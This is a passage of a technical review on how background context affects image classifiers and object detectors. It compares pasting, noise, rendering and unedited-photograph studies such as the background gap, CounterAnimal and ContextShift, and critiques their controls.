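Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how common such changes were by moving pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. For each position, they compared the boxes around the original objects before and after the edit. They used a fairly loose criterion, an average overlap of 0.5 between old and new boxes of the same class, and found that the pasted object disrupted the original detections in 20.6 percent of positions. The figure fell to 4.5 percent when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered part of an original detection. Much of the disruption therefore seems to come from one object hiding another, although some occurred at a distance.

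The researchers also copied objects to a new place in the same picture, so the copies still matched the scene and the other objects. Errors still occurred. In one picture, the detector labelled a cow's foot a "remote" when the copied cow was near a television. Context may have contributed to that label, but the original picture already contained both the cow and the television.

Rosenfeld and colleagues list several possible causes:

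- The pasted object partly hides others, which detectors have always found difficult.
- Pasting creates abrupt edges that are unlike the edges in the training photographs.
- Some layers of a network summarise groups of neighbouring units, which can make the output change when an object shifts slightly.
- The picture contains combinations that the network may never have met in training, such as elephants and books.
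- Detectors discard a box that overlaps a more confident one. If the pasted object hides the more confident object, the discarded box can reappear and set off further changes.
- The features that a detector uses to classify an object also include information from pixels that don't belong to it.

Only the fourth is context in the sense of which objects usually appear together. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the last, which they call feature interference, causes most of the errors. They illustrate it with a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Random noise is not evidence of a dog, so the surroundings can change a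 label without suggesting a different object.

### The background gap

Comparing a composite image with the untouched original mixes the effect of the new background with the effect of pasting. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Noise or Signal* by pasting the object into both of the pictures they compared.

1. Group 370 or so ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set has 450 photographs of each.
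2. Cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background, and remove the test pictures in which it did badly.
3. Make a background from each photograph by taking the largest rectangular strip outside the object's box and repeating it until it fills the frame.
4. Paste each object onto a background from another photograph of its own class, and separately onto a background from a random class.
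5. Subtract the accuracy on the second set from the accuracy on the first. The result is the background gap.

Both sets contain cut edges and repeated strips. If these flaws affect classification equally in both sets, the subtraction cancels their effect and leaves only the effect of the background's class.

ResNet-50 correctly classified 82.3 percent of objects on backgrounds from their own class and 76.3 percent on random backgrounds, a background gap of 6.0 points. The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points across five classifiers trained on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points across five that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine broad classes. The researchers don't know why the second group relied more on backgrounds. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs hardly changed it.

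Their accuracies on untouched photographs also show how much was lost before the background's class changed at all.

| Classifier and training | Untouched photograph | Background of own class | Random background | Lost in the first step | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
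| ResNet-50, nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |

Each of the two versions of ResNet-50 lost about 20 points in total, but the share of the loss due to the background's class differed greatly. For the version trained on ImageNet, it was less than a third. Someone who compared only the untouched photographs with the random backgrounds would wrongly conclude that both versions depended equally on context.

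Part of the loss in the first step may also be an effect of context that the background gap leaves out. For example, a duck placed on a strip of forest from a photograph of an owl has a background from the right class, but it is no longer on a pond. The gap is also slightly too small if the random backgrounds include the object's own class about one time in nine, as the description suggests.

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested another trained version of ResNet-50 on most of the same pictures. That version lost only 6.3 points in the first step, less than half as much as Xiao and colleagues' version, but its background gap was almost the same, at 5.8 points. This is some evidence that the gap doesn't simply grow with a classifier's difficulty in handling pasted objects.

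### Two figures without the control

Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5 percent of objects had at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class. This is a worst-case figure because they tried many backgrounds for each object, and such a search can also select unlucky edges or stray pixels. By comparison, the most effective insect background made a classifier output "insect" for 52 percent of the other objects. Xiao and colleagues classed only about 3 percent of untouched photographs as cases where the background fooled the network.

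They also report that a network trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify 35 percent of the test photographs correctly. They counted a photograph as needing it if the network was right about the original but wrong about the object on a random background. This includes photographs that the network got wrong because of the pasting, so the 35 percent is probably best read as an upper estimate. The network's accuracy was 86.0 percent on the originals, 73.8 percent on backgrounds of the same class and 53.6 percent on random ones, so more than a third of the drop appeared even when the background's class stayed the same.

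### Artifacts that don't cancel

The background gap measures context alone only if pasting does the same damage in both sets. There is reason to think it does more damage on random backgrounds. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists the usual compositing artifacts as mismatched light direction, shadows and colour tone, and possible errors of scale and perspective. Most of these depend on which two photographs are combined.

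Photographs of insects are often close-ups, with a blurred leaf filling the frame. Another insect pasted onto that leaf will be roughly the right size and in similar light, but a lorry will be out of place and also have the wrong scale and lighting. Relative size is a form of context, so its effect is a legitimate part of what the gap measures. A wrong shadow is harder to count as context, because it is a sign that the picture was edited rather than a sign of where the object was.

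Composite images can also contain leftover pixels from the original photographs. If a photograph shows two dogs but only one has a bounding box, the second may remain in the background, where it would help the classifier when the pasted object is a dog and mislead it when the object is a fish. Xiao and colleagues removed such pictures from the test set by hand. Conversely, a cut-out object can keep a rim of its old background. The rim blends into a background of the same class and adds correct evidence, but it makes the object's edge more visible on a random background.

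In one of their experiments, they trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so the background was unrelated to the class. It scored 71.3 percent on test images with backgrounds from the object's own class and 71.5 percent on those with random backgrounds. If one set had been much harder for reasons other than learned associations, this network's scores should have shown a clear gap too. However, it had trained on composites and may have learned to ignore their flaws.

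The other network trained only on cut-out objects against black, so it should have learned nothing about backgrounds. But it scored 47.6 percent when objects were placed on backgrounds from their own class and 35.9 percent when the backgrounds were random, a gap of nearly 12 points. It also classified about 23 percent of background-only images correctly, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the size of the missing object provides some information in the background-only images. Another likely source is scraps of background left around the training cut-outs, since they checked only the test cut-outs by hand. A training or test set labelled "foreground only" may therefore still contain some background.

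### Noise on one region

Researchers can also avoid cut-outs from other photographs by leaving the object in place and altering only part of the picture. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues hired people to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. They then added random noise to either the object or its background and compared classification accuracy in the two cases. The object keeps its original lighting, scale, position and neighbours.

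Some networks cope with noise better than others wherever it is, so Moayeri and colleagues divided the difference by the largest one possible at that overall accuracy:

relative foreground sensitivity = (A_b − A_f) / (2 × min(A, 1 − A))

Here A_b is the accuracy with noise on the background, A_f the accuracy with noise on the object, and A the average of the two. The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean noise on the object does relatively more harm. Suppose one network scores 80 percent with a noisy background and 60 percent with a noisy object. Its sensitivity is 0.2 / (2 × 0.3), or 0.33. A second network scores 95 and 85 percent, which gives 0.1 / (2 × 0.1), or 0.5. The second network depends more on the object by this measure, even though its two accuracies differ by less.

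On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object, but for some classes, including ships, noise on the background often reduced accuracy more. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to mislead it, made ResNets rely relatively more on the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) found the same effect with a similar test on all 1000 ImageNet classes.

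The two studies reach different conclusions about transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compare them. Singla and colleagues gave transformers an average score of 0.23, against 0.41 for convolutional networks, and concluded that transformers rely more on surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers became more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets hardly changed. The noise level may explain part of the disagreement. Singla and colleagues used only one level, close to the second weakest of the seven that Moayeri and colleagues used. At weak levels, Moayeri and colleagues also found that transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets. The masks differed as well. Moayeri and colleagues used outlines drawn by hand, while Singla and colleagues used heat maps of the features that workers judged to be part of the object. They widened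 these maps because the maps often missed some of the object.

These tests rightly assume that noise in a region should have no effect if the network doesn't use that region. But an effect doesn't show that the network was using the region's content as evidence. The noise may have disturbed features that the network computes for the object, as when it changed the network's label for Rosenfeld and colleagues' cat to "dog". Noise also removes information without supplying misleading information, so putting a boat in front of static doesn't test how the network handles a conflict between an object and its surroundings, as putting the boat on a motorway does.

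Adhikari and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on the same photographs. Replacing or blacking out the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.0 points on average, while adding fog, snow, blur, noise or coarse pixels to the existing background lowered it by 2.5. They interpret the difference as evidence that the model relies strongly on context. The result is consistent with that interpretation, since a foggy road still looks like a road. But only the first group of pictures contained cut-outs, so the 7.5-point difference also includes the effect of pasting.

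### Rendered scenes and generated backgrounds

A 3D simulator solves most of the problems of pasting because it draws the object and the room together, with consistent light, shadows and perspective and nothing to cut out. Bomatter and colleagues' household simulator also let them change one relation at a time, across 15,773 test images of 36 kinds of object. In some images, they enlarged the object two to four times. An enlarged object covers more pixels and should be easier to recognise, so a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the wrong size did harm. Accuracy did drop for the network they designed to combine objects with their surroundings.

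The drawback of rendering is that the pictures don't look like the photographs the networks had trained on. Only 16 of the 36 kinds of object were also in the training set. Comparing one rendered scene with another removes much of this difference because both are artificial, which is also why Xiao and colleagues pasted both sets. But a network that finds a rendered mug hard to recognise may rely on the room more than it would with a photographed one, which would exaggerate the effect of context. Bomatter and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on pasted and real photographs, and found that a pasted object gained less from a matching scene than an object in its unedited photograph.

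Image generators can paint a new scene around a photographed object, which can soften the hard boundary and produce a background that suits the object's light and perspective. But the generator may also repaint the object. *ObjectCompose* (2024), which changes backgrounds in this way, shows examples in which an earlier editing method, LANCE, failed to preserve the object's identity. If an edit turns the object into something else, a classifier that gives it a different label may be right.

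Image generators have also learned from photographs, so they may put back the associations that an experiment is meant to remove. Xiao and colleagues filled their backgrounds with repeated strips because they worried that a network used to fill a hole in a picture of a flower might have learned to paint an insect there. Shetty and colleagues ran the same risk when they used inpainting to fill the holes left by removed objects. Inpainting avoids pasting in a foreign object, but the filled area may contain a trace of whatever usually appears there.

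### Blending, and pasting an object back

Blending tries to hide the join between a real object and a real background. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization* describes two families of blending methods but tests neither. Seamless cloning preserves the contrasts within the object while making its colours continuous with the background at the edge. Learned harmonization uses a trained network to adapt the object's colours to the new scene. Both reduce differences in tone by changing the object. A white lorry blended into the sea might turn blue, and a lower score for "lorry" could then come from its colour rather than the new background. *ContextShift* makes milder changes, trimming a pixel from the edge, matching brightness and blurring slightly.

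Editing can also leave traces unrelated to how the picture looks. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that detect replaced backgrounds. It includes control images with matched processing and tests whether programs rely on file properties or flaws in the cut-out. Studies of context need the same precaution, because an extra round of resizing or compression applied only to the mismatched pictures may lower accuracy by itself.

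Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured the effect of pasting by putting each object back into its own photograph. The scene, light and scale are then correct, so any change in accuracy comes from the blending and from one extra crop and resize. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8, or one percentage point. On the first set of photographs, 18 of 20 classifiers passed, but on a second set only 14 of the 20 did.

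The main experiment used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, and all objects were the same size. Li used one group of classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning a different background to each kind of object, then tested it on the 14 classifiers in a second group, using new photographs. Their accuracy was 50.3 percent for random assignments and 43.7 percent for the hardest assignment, a drop of 6.6 percentage points. Both figures come from the same cut-outs and backgrounds in different combinations, so a badly cut object affects both equally. Blurring the edges or trimming a pixel from them changed the drop by less than half a point, so hard edges are unlikely to explain it.

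The check counts only the net change, so a classifier that lost fifty correct answers and gained fifty others would pass. It also can't detect harm from the mismatches in light and scale that appear when an object moves to a new scene, because an object in its own photograph has the right light and scale.

Li's results also leave it unclear what makes a background hard. For the classifiers used to choose the assignment, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. Pasting can't explain that difference, because the aeroplanes were cut-outs in all three cases. The rarity of the pairing doesn't explain it well either, because buildings appear in 37 percent of COCO's photographs of aeroplanes. A wall of windows may be a busy pattern that makes any outline hard to pick out, or it may strongly suggest another label.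 Either could happen without the classifier having learned that aeroplanes and buildings don't belong together.

### Controls to look for

No single method removes every artifact, but a reader can reasonably expect a study of edited pictures to include most of the following:

- Accuracy on untouched photographs, on pasted objects in matching context and on pasted objects in mismatched context, reported separately.
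- The same cut-outs in both pasted conditions, with the same resizing, blending and compression.
- Objects pasted back into their own photographs, to measure the cost of editing alone.
- A plain background, and some mismatched backgrounds that are as busy and as well lit as the matching ones.
- A check by eye for leftover pixels, in the training pictures as well as the test pictures, and for changes to the object if a generator made the background.
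- A second test of any "worst" background, on objects and classifiers that played no part in choosing it.
- A comparison with unedited photographs that show the same kind of mismatch.

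## Whether unedited photographs show the same effect

An unedited photograph of a polar bear on grass has no cut edges or mismatched shadows, so editing can't explain a classifier's error. But the bear may differ from bears on snow in pose, distance from the camera and season, and any of these could cause the error. Researchers have built several collections of unedited photographs that include unusual settings. Models do worse in those settings, but it is much harder to show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the setting itself.

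### Household objects in odd positions

ObjectNet (Barbu et al., 2019) contains photographs of everyday objects that people can easily move. The backgrounds vary widely, but so do the viewpoint and the object's orientation. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 77.2 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs but only 36.6 percent of ObjectNet's.

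That loss of 41 points combines the effects of rotation, viewpoint and background. In a later re-analysis, Ali Borji cropped each photograph to a box around the object before giving it to classifiers. Their accuracy improved but stayed far below their accuracy on ImageNet. The same was true of ConvNeXt in tests by Janouskova and colleagues. With crops, it still scored 43 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Unfamiliar angles are a simpler explanation for most of the remaining loss than the background still visible in the crops.

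### Searching for unusual settings

Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, searched for specific mismatches between object and setting. A search for "bird" mostly returns birds in their usual places, but a search for "bird indoors" still finds a few relevant pictures. They gathered about 37,000 photographs this way, covering ten kinds of object: trucks, cars, planes, ships, cats, dogs, horses, deer, frogs and birds. Paid workers then checked the pictures and recorded the time of day, weather and location. The finished collection has about 21,000 photographs.

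Kattakinda and Feizi called a location uncommon for an object if few of the photographs showed the two together, as with ships on grass. They also treated night, rain, snow and fog as uncommon. They tested eight models, including CLIP, and sorted the photographs by how many of the three attributes (location, time of day and weather) were uncommon. Any of ImageNet's dog breeds counted as a correct answer for a dog. All eight models did significantly worse in uncommon settings.

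Some of that loss comes from poor image quality and has little to do with context. Kattakinda and Feizi point out that photographs taken at night often lack detail and are noisy, and that bad weather also degrades a picture. A car in fog is therefore harder to recognise even if the model has learned nothing about where cars usually appear. Location is a better test, but some pairings are very rare in the collection, which has 46 photographs of trucks with water, 10 of deer indoors and 7 of frogs in snow.

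The object itself may also change with the location. Kattakinda and Feizi counted planes on water as uncommon because ImageNet's two plane labels cover airliners and warplanes, which seldom land on water. A plane on water is likely to be a seaplane, which has floats that airliners and warplanes lack. A model that mislabels it may be reacting to the unfamiliar shape.

To check their choice of locations, Kattakinda and Feizi measured how far each photograph departed from ImageNet, using statistics of a network's internal features. They set a threshold that only 5 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs exceed. Uncommon locations generally had more photographs above it, but the differences were often small, such as 61.8 percent for ships on water and 63.5 percent for ships on grass. Most of the ships looked unusual by this measure even in their usual settings, so it is important to compare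 common and uncommon photographs within FOCUS, as the researchers did, rather than FOCUS with ImageNet.

### Forty-five animals on two backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a collection called CounterAnimal to test CLIP models. They used photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife, and proceeded as follows:

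1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, using names from ImageNet's list of classes.
2. Discard photographs that are mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal is largely hidden or doesn't fill most of the picture.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph by hand, as water, snow, grass, sky, tree and so on.
4. Run one CLIP model on the photographs, and keep the animals for which its accuracy varies by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
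5. For each of these animals, put the photographs with the background on which the model did best in an "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst in a "hard" group.

The final set had 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For polar bears, the easy background was snow and the hard one was grass. The model used for the selection, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M collection of images and captions, correctly labelled 97.6 percent of the bears on snow and 70.9 percent of those on grass.

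The table gives average accuracy in percent for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. The first five are CLIP models, and the last three are ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (the selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
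| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14, larger input | DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Across all the models, the drop ranged from 6.56 to 30.18 points for CLIP and from 7.65 to 20.31 for the ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have learned associations between animals and backgrounds, and that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these associations. But the difference is small when the two kinds of model are about equally accurate on the easy group. ConvNeXt-L lost 1.7 points less than the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. Wang and colleagues also used a CLIP model to select the hard backgrounds, so one would expect other CLIP models to do a little worse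 on them anyway.

### How the selection affects the result

The first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), called the two groups "common" and "counter" and described them as animals on frequent and less frequent backgrounds. But the groups were already chosen by CLIP's accuracy, not by how frequent the backgrounds were. The final version uses the more accurate names "easy" and "hard", but *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, still describes the groups as showing typical and uncommon backgrounds.

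Choosing the best and worst backgrounds by a model's accuracy guarantees a drop for that model, even if some of the differences are due to chance. Each animal has on average about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs. With accuracy near 50 percent, random variation would produce a typical difference of about 6 points, more than the minimum of 5 that Wang and colleagues required. Chance can't explain most of the result, because the smallest drop for any animal was 10 points for the model used to choose the backgrounds. But it probably inflates the average drop of 30 points.

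For black storks, for example, the selecting model's accuracy was 63 points lower against the sky than on grass, while the accuracy of four other CLIP models fell by 7 to 24 points. For beavers, two of these models did better on the "hard" background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted to the model they used for some animals.

They also found that the wording of the labels affects the drop. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name. When the researchers averaged over 80 wordings, the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They concluded that the selection had overfitted mainly to the wording and less to the model.

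Even so, the easy backgrounds seem to be more common. Wang and colleagues used an online search tool to count how often 44 of the animals appeared on each background in training images. The easy background was more frequent for 36 animals, the hard one was more frequent for 7, and the two were equally frequent for 1. Many of the counts are tiny, but they support the idea that CLIP does better on backgrounds that appeared more often with the animal in its training images.

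### The dispute over the cause

A correlation between background and accuracy doesn't show that the background caused the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find which part of each picture led CLIP to the wrong label. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from the network, and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakens. If the patches whose removal weakens the match most lie mainly outside the animal, they attribute the error to the background.

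A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy group and 46.6 percent of the hard one. The share of errors attributed to the background was almost the same, at 6.23 and 7.26 percent. These errors therefore affected about 2.0 percent of all easy photographs and 3.4 percent of hard ones. That 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rates.

Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals. CLIP labelled a jaguar "cheetah", for example, even though it was relying on the animal itself. Agarwal and colleagues also report that CLIP correctly labelled a picture of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, because of the surrounding water. High scores on the easy group and low scores on the hard group therefore don't show whether the model relied on the animal or the background.

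In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to separate the objects in each picture from the background, then gave the classifier one object at a time. If the background had caused the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard groups, removing it should have closed the gap. Two CLIP models had gaps of about 10 and 6 points, and masking the background left both nearly unchanged.

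This is strong evidence about those two models, but their gaps were small to begin with. A model that loses 20 or 30 points may rely on the background more. Janouskova and colleagues cropped the same photographs and found a similar result for two further models. Cropping reduced ConvNeXt's gap from 15.7 to 11.6 points and SigLIP2's from 9.6 to 8.0, so most of each gap remained.

A different objection to Agarwal and colleagues' small percentages is that context can also cause confusions between similar animals. Suppose a cheetah is sitting in a tree. Its coat favours "cheetah" over "leopard" by 2 to 1, but the tree favours "leopard" by 4 to 1, so a model that combines the two will output "leopard". Most of the evidence for a spotted cat comes from the animal, so this method might well count the error as a confusion between similar species, although the same animal on grass would have been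 labelled correctly. The method shows which region contributed most to the wrong label, which isn't always the region that changed the label from right to wrong.

The two sides agree that CLIP uses backgrounds but disagree about how much of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal comes from them. Agarwal and colleagues built their own test collection, COVAR, by using an image generator to give photographed objects from 33 classes 20 different backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy on these images was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. These images share the weaknesses of other generated images, including the possibility that the generator altered the object.

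### What else could make the hard group hard

Agarwal and colleagues say the two groups differ in viewpoint, scale, pose and composition. For flamingos, the easy background is water and the hard one is sky. A flamingo in front of the sky is usually flying with its neck and legs stretched out, which gives it a very different outline. The same may be true of pelicans and black storks, whose hard background is also the sky.

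For the whiptail, a small lizard, the hard background is a person, presumably someone holding the animal. Holding it changes its pose and may hide part of it behind fingers. The selecting model's accuracy fell from 60.6 percent on bare earth to 4.0 percent with a person. Accuracy also fell by 45 to 56 points in four other CLIP models, which suggests that the difficulty is real. These results don't show whether it comes from the hand as a background or from the way the hand holds the lizard.

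Arctic foxes are white in winter and usually brown or grey in summer, so a fox on grass is likely to have a different coat from a fox on snow. ImageNet's label for the class includes the name "white fox". The selecting model's accuracy on these foxes fell from 67.5 percent on snow to 26.1 percent on grass. The search of training images had found slightly more of them on grass than on snow, so the coat is a more plausible cause of the drop than the rarity of the background.

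The largest drop is easier to connect with context. The selecting model correctly labelled 68.9 percent of water snakes in water but only 1.2 percent of those on the ground. Many species of snake look alike, so the habitat is useful evidence, and on land the model has little except the pattern of the scales to identify a water snake. For CLIP, the name may also contribute, because a picture of a water snake in water shows both water and a snake.

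Wang and colleagues removed one alternative explanation for the drop by discarding animals that were largely hidden or didn't fill most of the picture, which limited differences in size and visibility. But they did not match the groups for pose, season or angle, so their results don't show that the background caused the whole drop. The published figure is best treated as a rough upper estimate of the background's effect.

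### Collections of failures

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes ImageNet-A as a set of 7,500 photographs that several ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong with high confidence. Each photograph shows a single kind of object and comes from one of 200 ImageNet classes, which the collectors chose to avoid overlapping definitions and confusion between very similar classes. ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, labelled only 4.5 percent of the photographs correctly.

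Such a low score mainly reflects how the photographs were selected. They were included because similar classifiers failed on them, whether the reason was a misleading background, an odd pose, poor light or something else. ImageNet-A has no matching group of photographs showing the same objects in their usual surroundings for comparison. Its scores can therefore show whether a newer model overcomes the difficulties of an older one, but finding out which of those difficulties came from context requires examining the failures one by one.

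### The share of ordinary errors

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the errors that ViT-3B, a very accurate classifier, made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Photographs that showed several things had several accepted labels. A panel of five reviewers looked at all 676 apparent mistakes and decided that 298 were correct or unclear, or had a faulty reference label. They then sorted the remaining 378 by type.

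| Type of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Confusion between similar classes | 64.0% |
| Object not on ImageNet's list, labelled as a similar class | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% |

The third type includes the errors that people usually blame on context. For example, a picture of a desk with a mouse and a monitor received the label "desktop computer", although no such computer was visible. The 13.8 percent share is about 52 photographs, or one in 385 of those tested. The share was 15.1 percent on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs, and 12.9 percent for a second model, Greedy Soups, on the original set.

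These figures could be too high, because the reviewers used the category both for labels that the surroundings may have suggested and for labels that don't resemble the object in the picture. The second kind of mistake needn't involve the surroundings. The figures could also be too low, because a mistake like the cheetah in the tree would count as a confusion between similar classes. The reviewers judged each mistake by looking at it and did not test whether the model's answer would change in a different setting.

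More recently, Agarwal and colleagues measured which regions of the picture supported the wrong label, and attributed 9.1 percent of CLIP ViT-B/16's ImageNet errors to the background. This is close to the reviewers' figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the reviewers relied on human judgement. CLIP also made many more errors than ViT-3B, so a smaller share of its errors can still be a larger number of photographs.

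Peychev and colleagues automated the sorting of errors and applied their program to 962 models. It attributes an error to a spurious correlation if the predicted class often appears with the correct one but isn't in the picture. It does so only after ruling out milder explanations, such as confusion between similar classes, so it too will miss cases in which context led the model to choose the wrong one of two similar classes. They found that errors attributed to spurious correlation were much more common for human-made objects than for animals and other organisms. Tests that use only animals, such as CounterAnimal, may therefore miss the classes in which misleading context is most common.

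They also found that a model's overall accuracy strongly predicts the share of each type of error, so no single percentage will hold for all models. For the few models with published estimates on ordinary ImageNet photographs, roughly 9 to 15 percent of errors have visible signs of misleading context. Context's true contribution could be larger, since none of these methods reliably counts cases where the background decided between nearly tied labels.

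The share of errors caused by context also depends on how often the photographs show settings unfamiliar to the system. Most ImageNet photographs show objects in expected settings, so context can rarely mislead the system. At the new camera-trap sites, every background was unfamiliar. Context probably caused a larger share of the errors there, judging by how much cropping helped.

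## How errors grow as object and scene diverge

Two benchmarks from 2026 arranged pairs of objects and scenes along a scale to test whether accuracy falls gradually as the mismatch grows. Comparing only a matching background with a mismatched one can show that accuracy falls, but not how. *ContextShift* found that detectors do best when object and scene are roughly unrelated, and worse when the pair is either very rare or very common. *How Far Is Too Far?*, which introduced the ImageNet-OOC1k benchmark, found that the average accuracy of classifiers falls steadily from the most closely related pairs to the least.

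| | Detector benchmark | Classifier benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 detectors | 35 classifiers |
| Main test | 1,079 objects on 30 new backgrounds each | 953,862 composites made with 260 backgrounds |
| Scale | How strongly object and scene are associated in photographs | How similar the object's class is to the class removed from the background |
| Best results | Near the middle of the scale | At the most similar end |

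### Ranking pairs by co-occurrence

*ContextShift* uses a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For an object o and a kind of scene p,

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / [−log₂ P(o, p)]

Here P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) is the share with both. The numerator compares how often the two appear in the same photograph to how often they would by chance. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

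Suppose surfboards and beaches each appear in one photograph out of 8. By chance, they would appear together in one out of 64. If they appear together in one out of 16, the numerator is log₂ 4, or 2, and the denominator is log₂ 16, or 4, so the NPMI is 0.5. If they appear together in one out of 256, the NPMI is −2/8, or −0.25. An NPMI of zero means they appear together as often as expected by chance.

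To estimate the real shares, the researchers ran the YOLO-World detector on the Places photographs and recorded which COCO classes it found in each kind of scene. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about zero with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

They then used 1,079 COCO photographs, each with a single labelled object (mostly vehicles, animals and furniture), and placed each object on 30 natural backgrounds spread along the NPMI scale. The table shows the average change from the original photographs.

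| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | All detections | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | −19% |
| D-FINE-L | +152% | −33% | −31% | −13% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | −11% |
| RF-DETR-L | +184% | −53% | −43% | −22% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | −7% |

These changes are relative, so a detector that originally missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227 percent rise. Average precision fell much less than missed objects rose, so anyone looking only at average precision would probably underestimate the problem.

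The fall in false detections is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used only new backgrounds without detectable objects. Ordinary photographs can contain unlabelled objects, and detecting one can count as a false detection.

The rise in missed objects also depends on how the results are averaged. The published figures weight equal stretches of the NPMI scale equally, even though pairs with extreme values are uncommon. In a control experiment, the researchers instead ranked backgrounds by how closely the spelling of the scene's name matched that of the object's name, which is effectively a random order. Missed objects then rose by 40 to 126 percent, which is probably a better guide to what happens on a randomly chosen background.

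Plain backgrounds increased errors less than natural ones did. On solid colours, the five detectors missed an average of 13 percent more objects. In a version of the natural-background test that used nearly all of COCO's validation photographs, they missed 24 to 72 percent more, and every detector did worse than it had on solid colours. This suggests that an unfamiliar scene can be worse than no scene. But natural backgrounds are also busier, and the two tests didn't score the same set of objects.

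### Why the middle might be best

All five detectors did best when the NPMI was near zero. The researchers checked whether the same was true of unedited photographs. They used a classifier trained on Places to label the scene in 4,952 COCO photographs, assigned an NPMI to each of 36,335 objects, and divided the objects by NPMI into five groups of equal size. The middle group again had the best results. In the group with the lowest NPMI, average precision was 23 to 35 percent lower than in the middle group, and detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects. In the group with the highest NPMI, average precision was 6 to 14 percent lower than in the middle group, and detectors missed 8 to 23 percent more objects.

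Errors on very common pairings are harder to explain than errors on rare ones. *ContextShift* suggests that detectors learn a narrow range of sizes, lighting and positions for the object in a familiar pair. A pasted object may fall outside that range even when the scene is the right kind. This is plausible for composites, but it doesn't readily explain the errors on the unedited photographs, in which the lighting, scale and position are all real.

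In those photographs, the five groups probably contained different kinds of object. People appear in most kinds of scene, so their NPMI will often be near zero. They are also very common in COCO, which gives detectors plenty of examples to learn from. Objects closely tied to one scene, such as cutlery in a restaurant, may be smaller and more crowded. The comparison doesn't match the groups for class or size, so the middle group may have contained easier objects. This matters less for the edited pictures, where the researchers compared each object with its original photograph.

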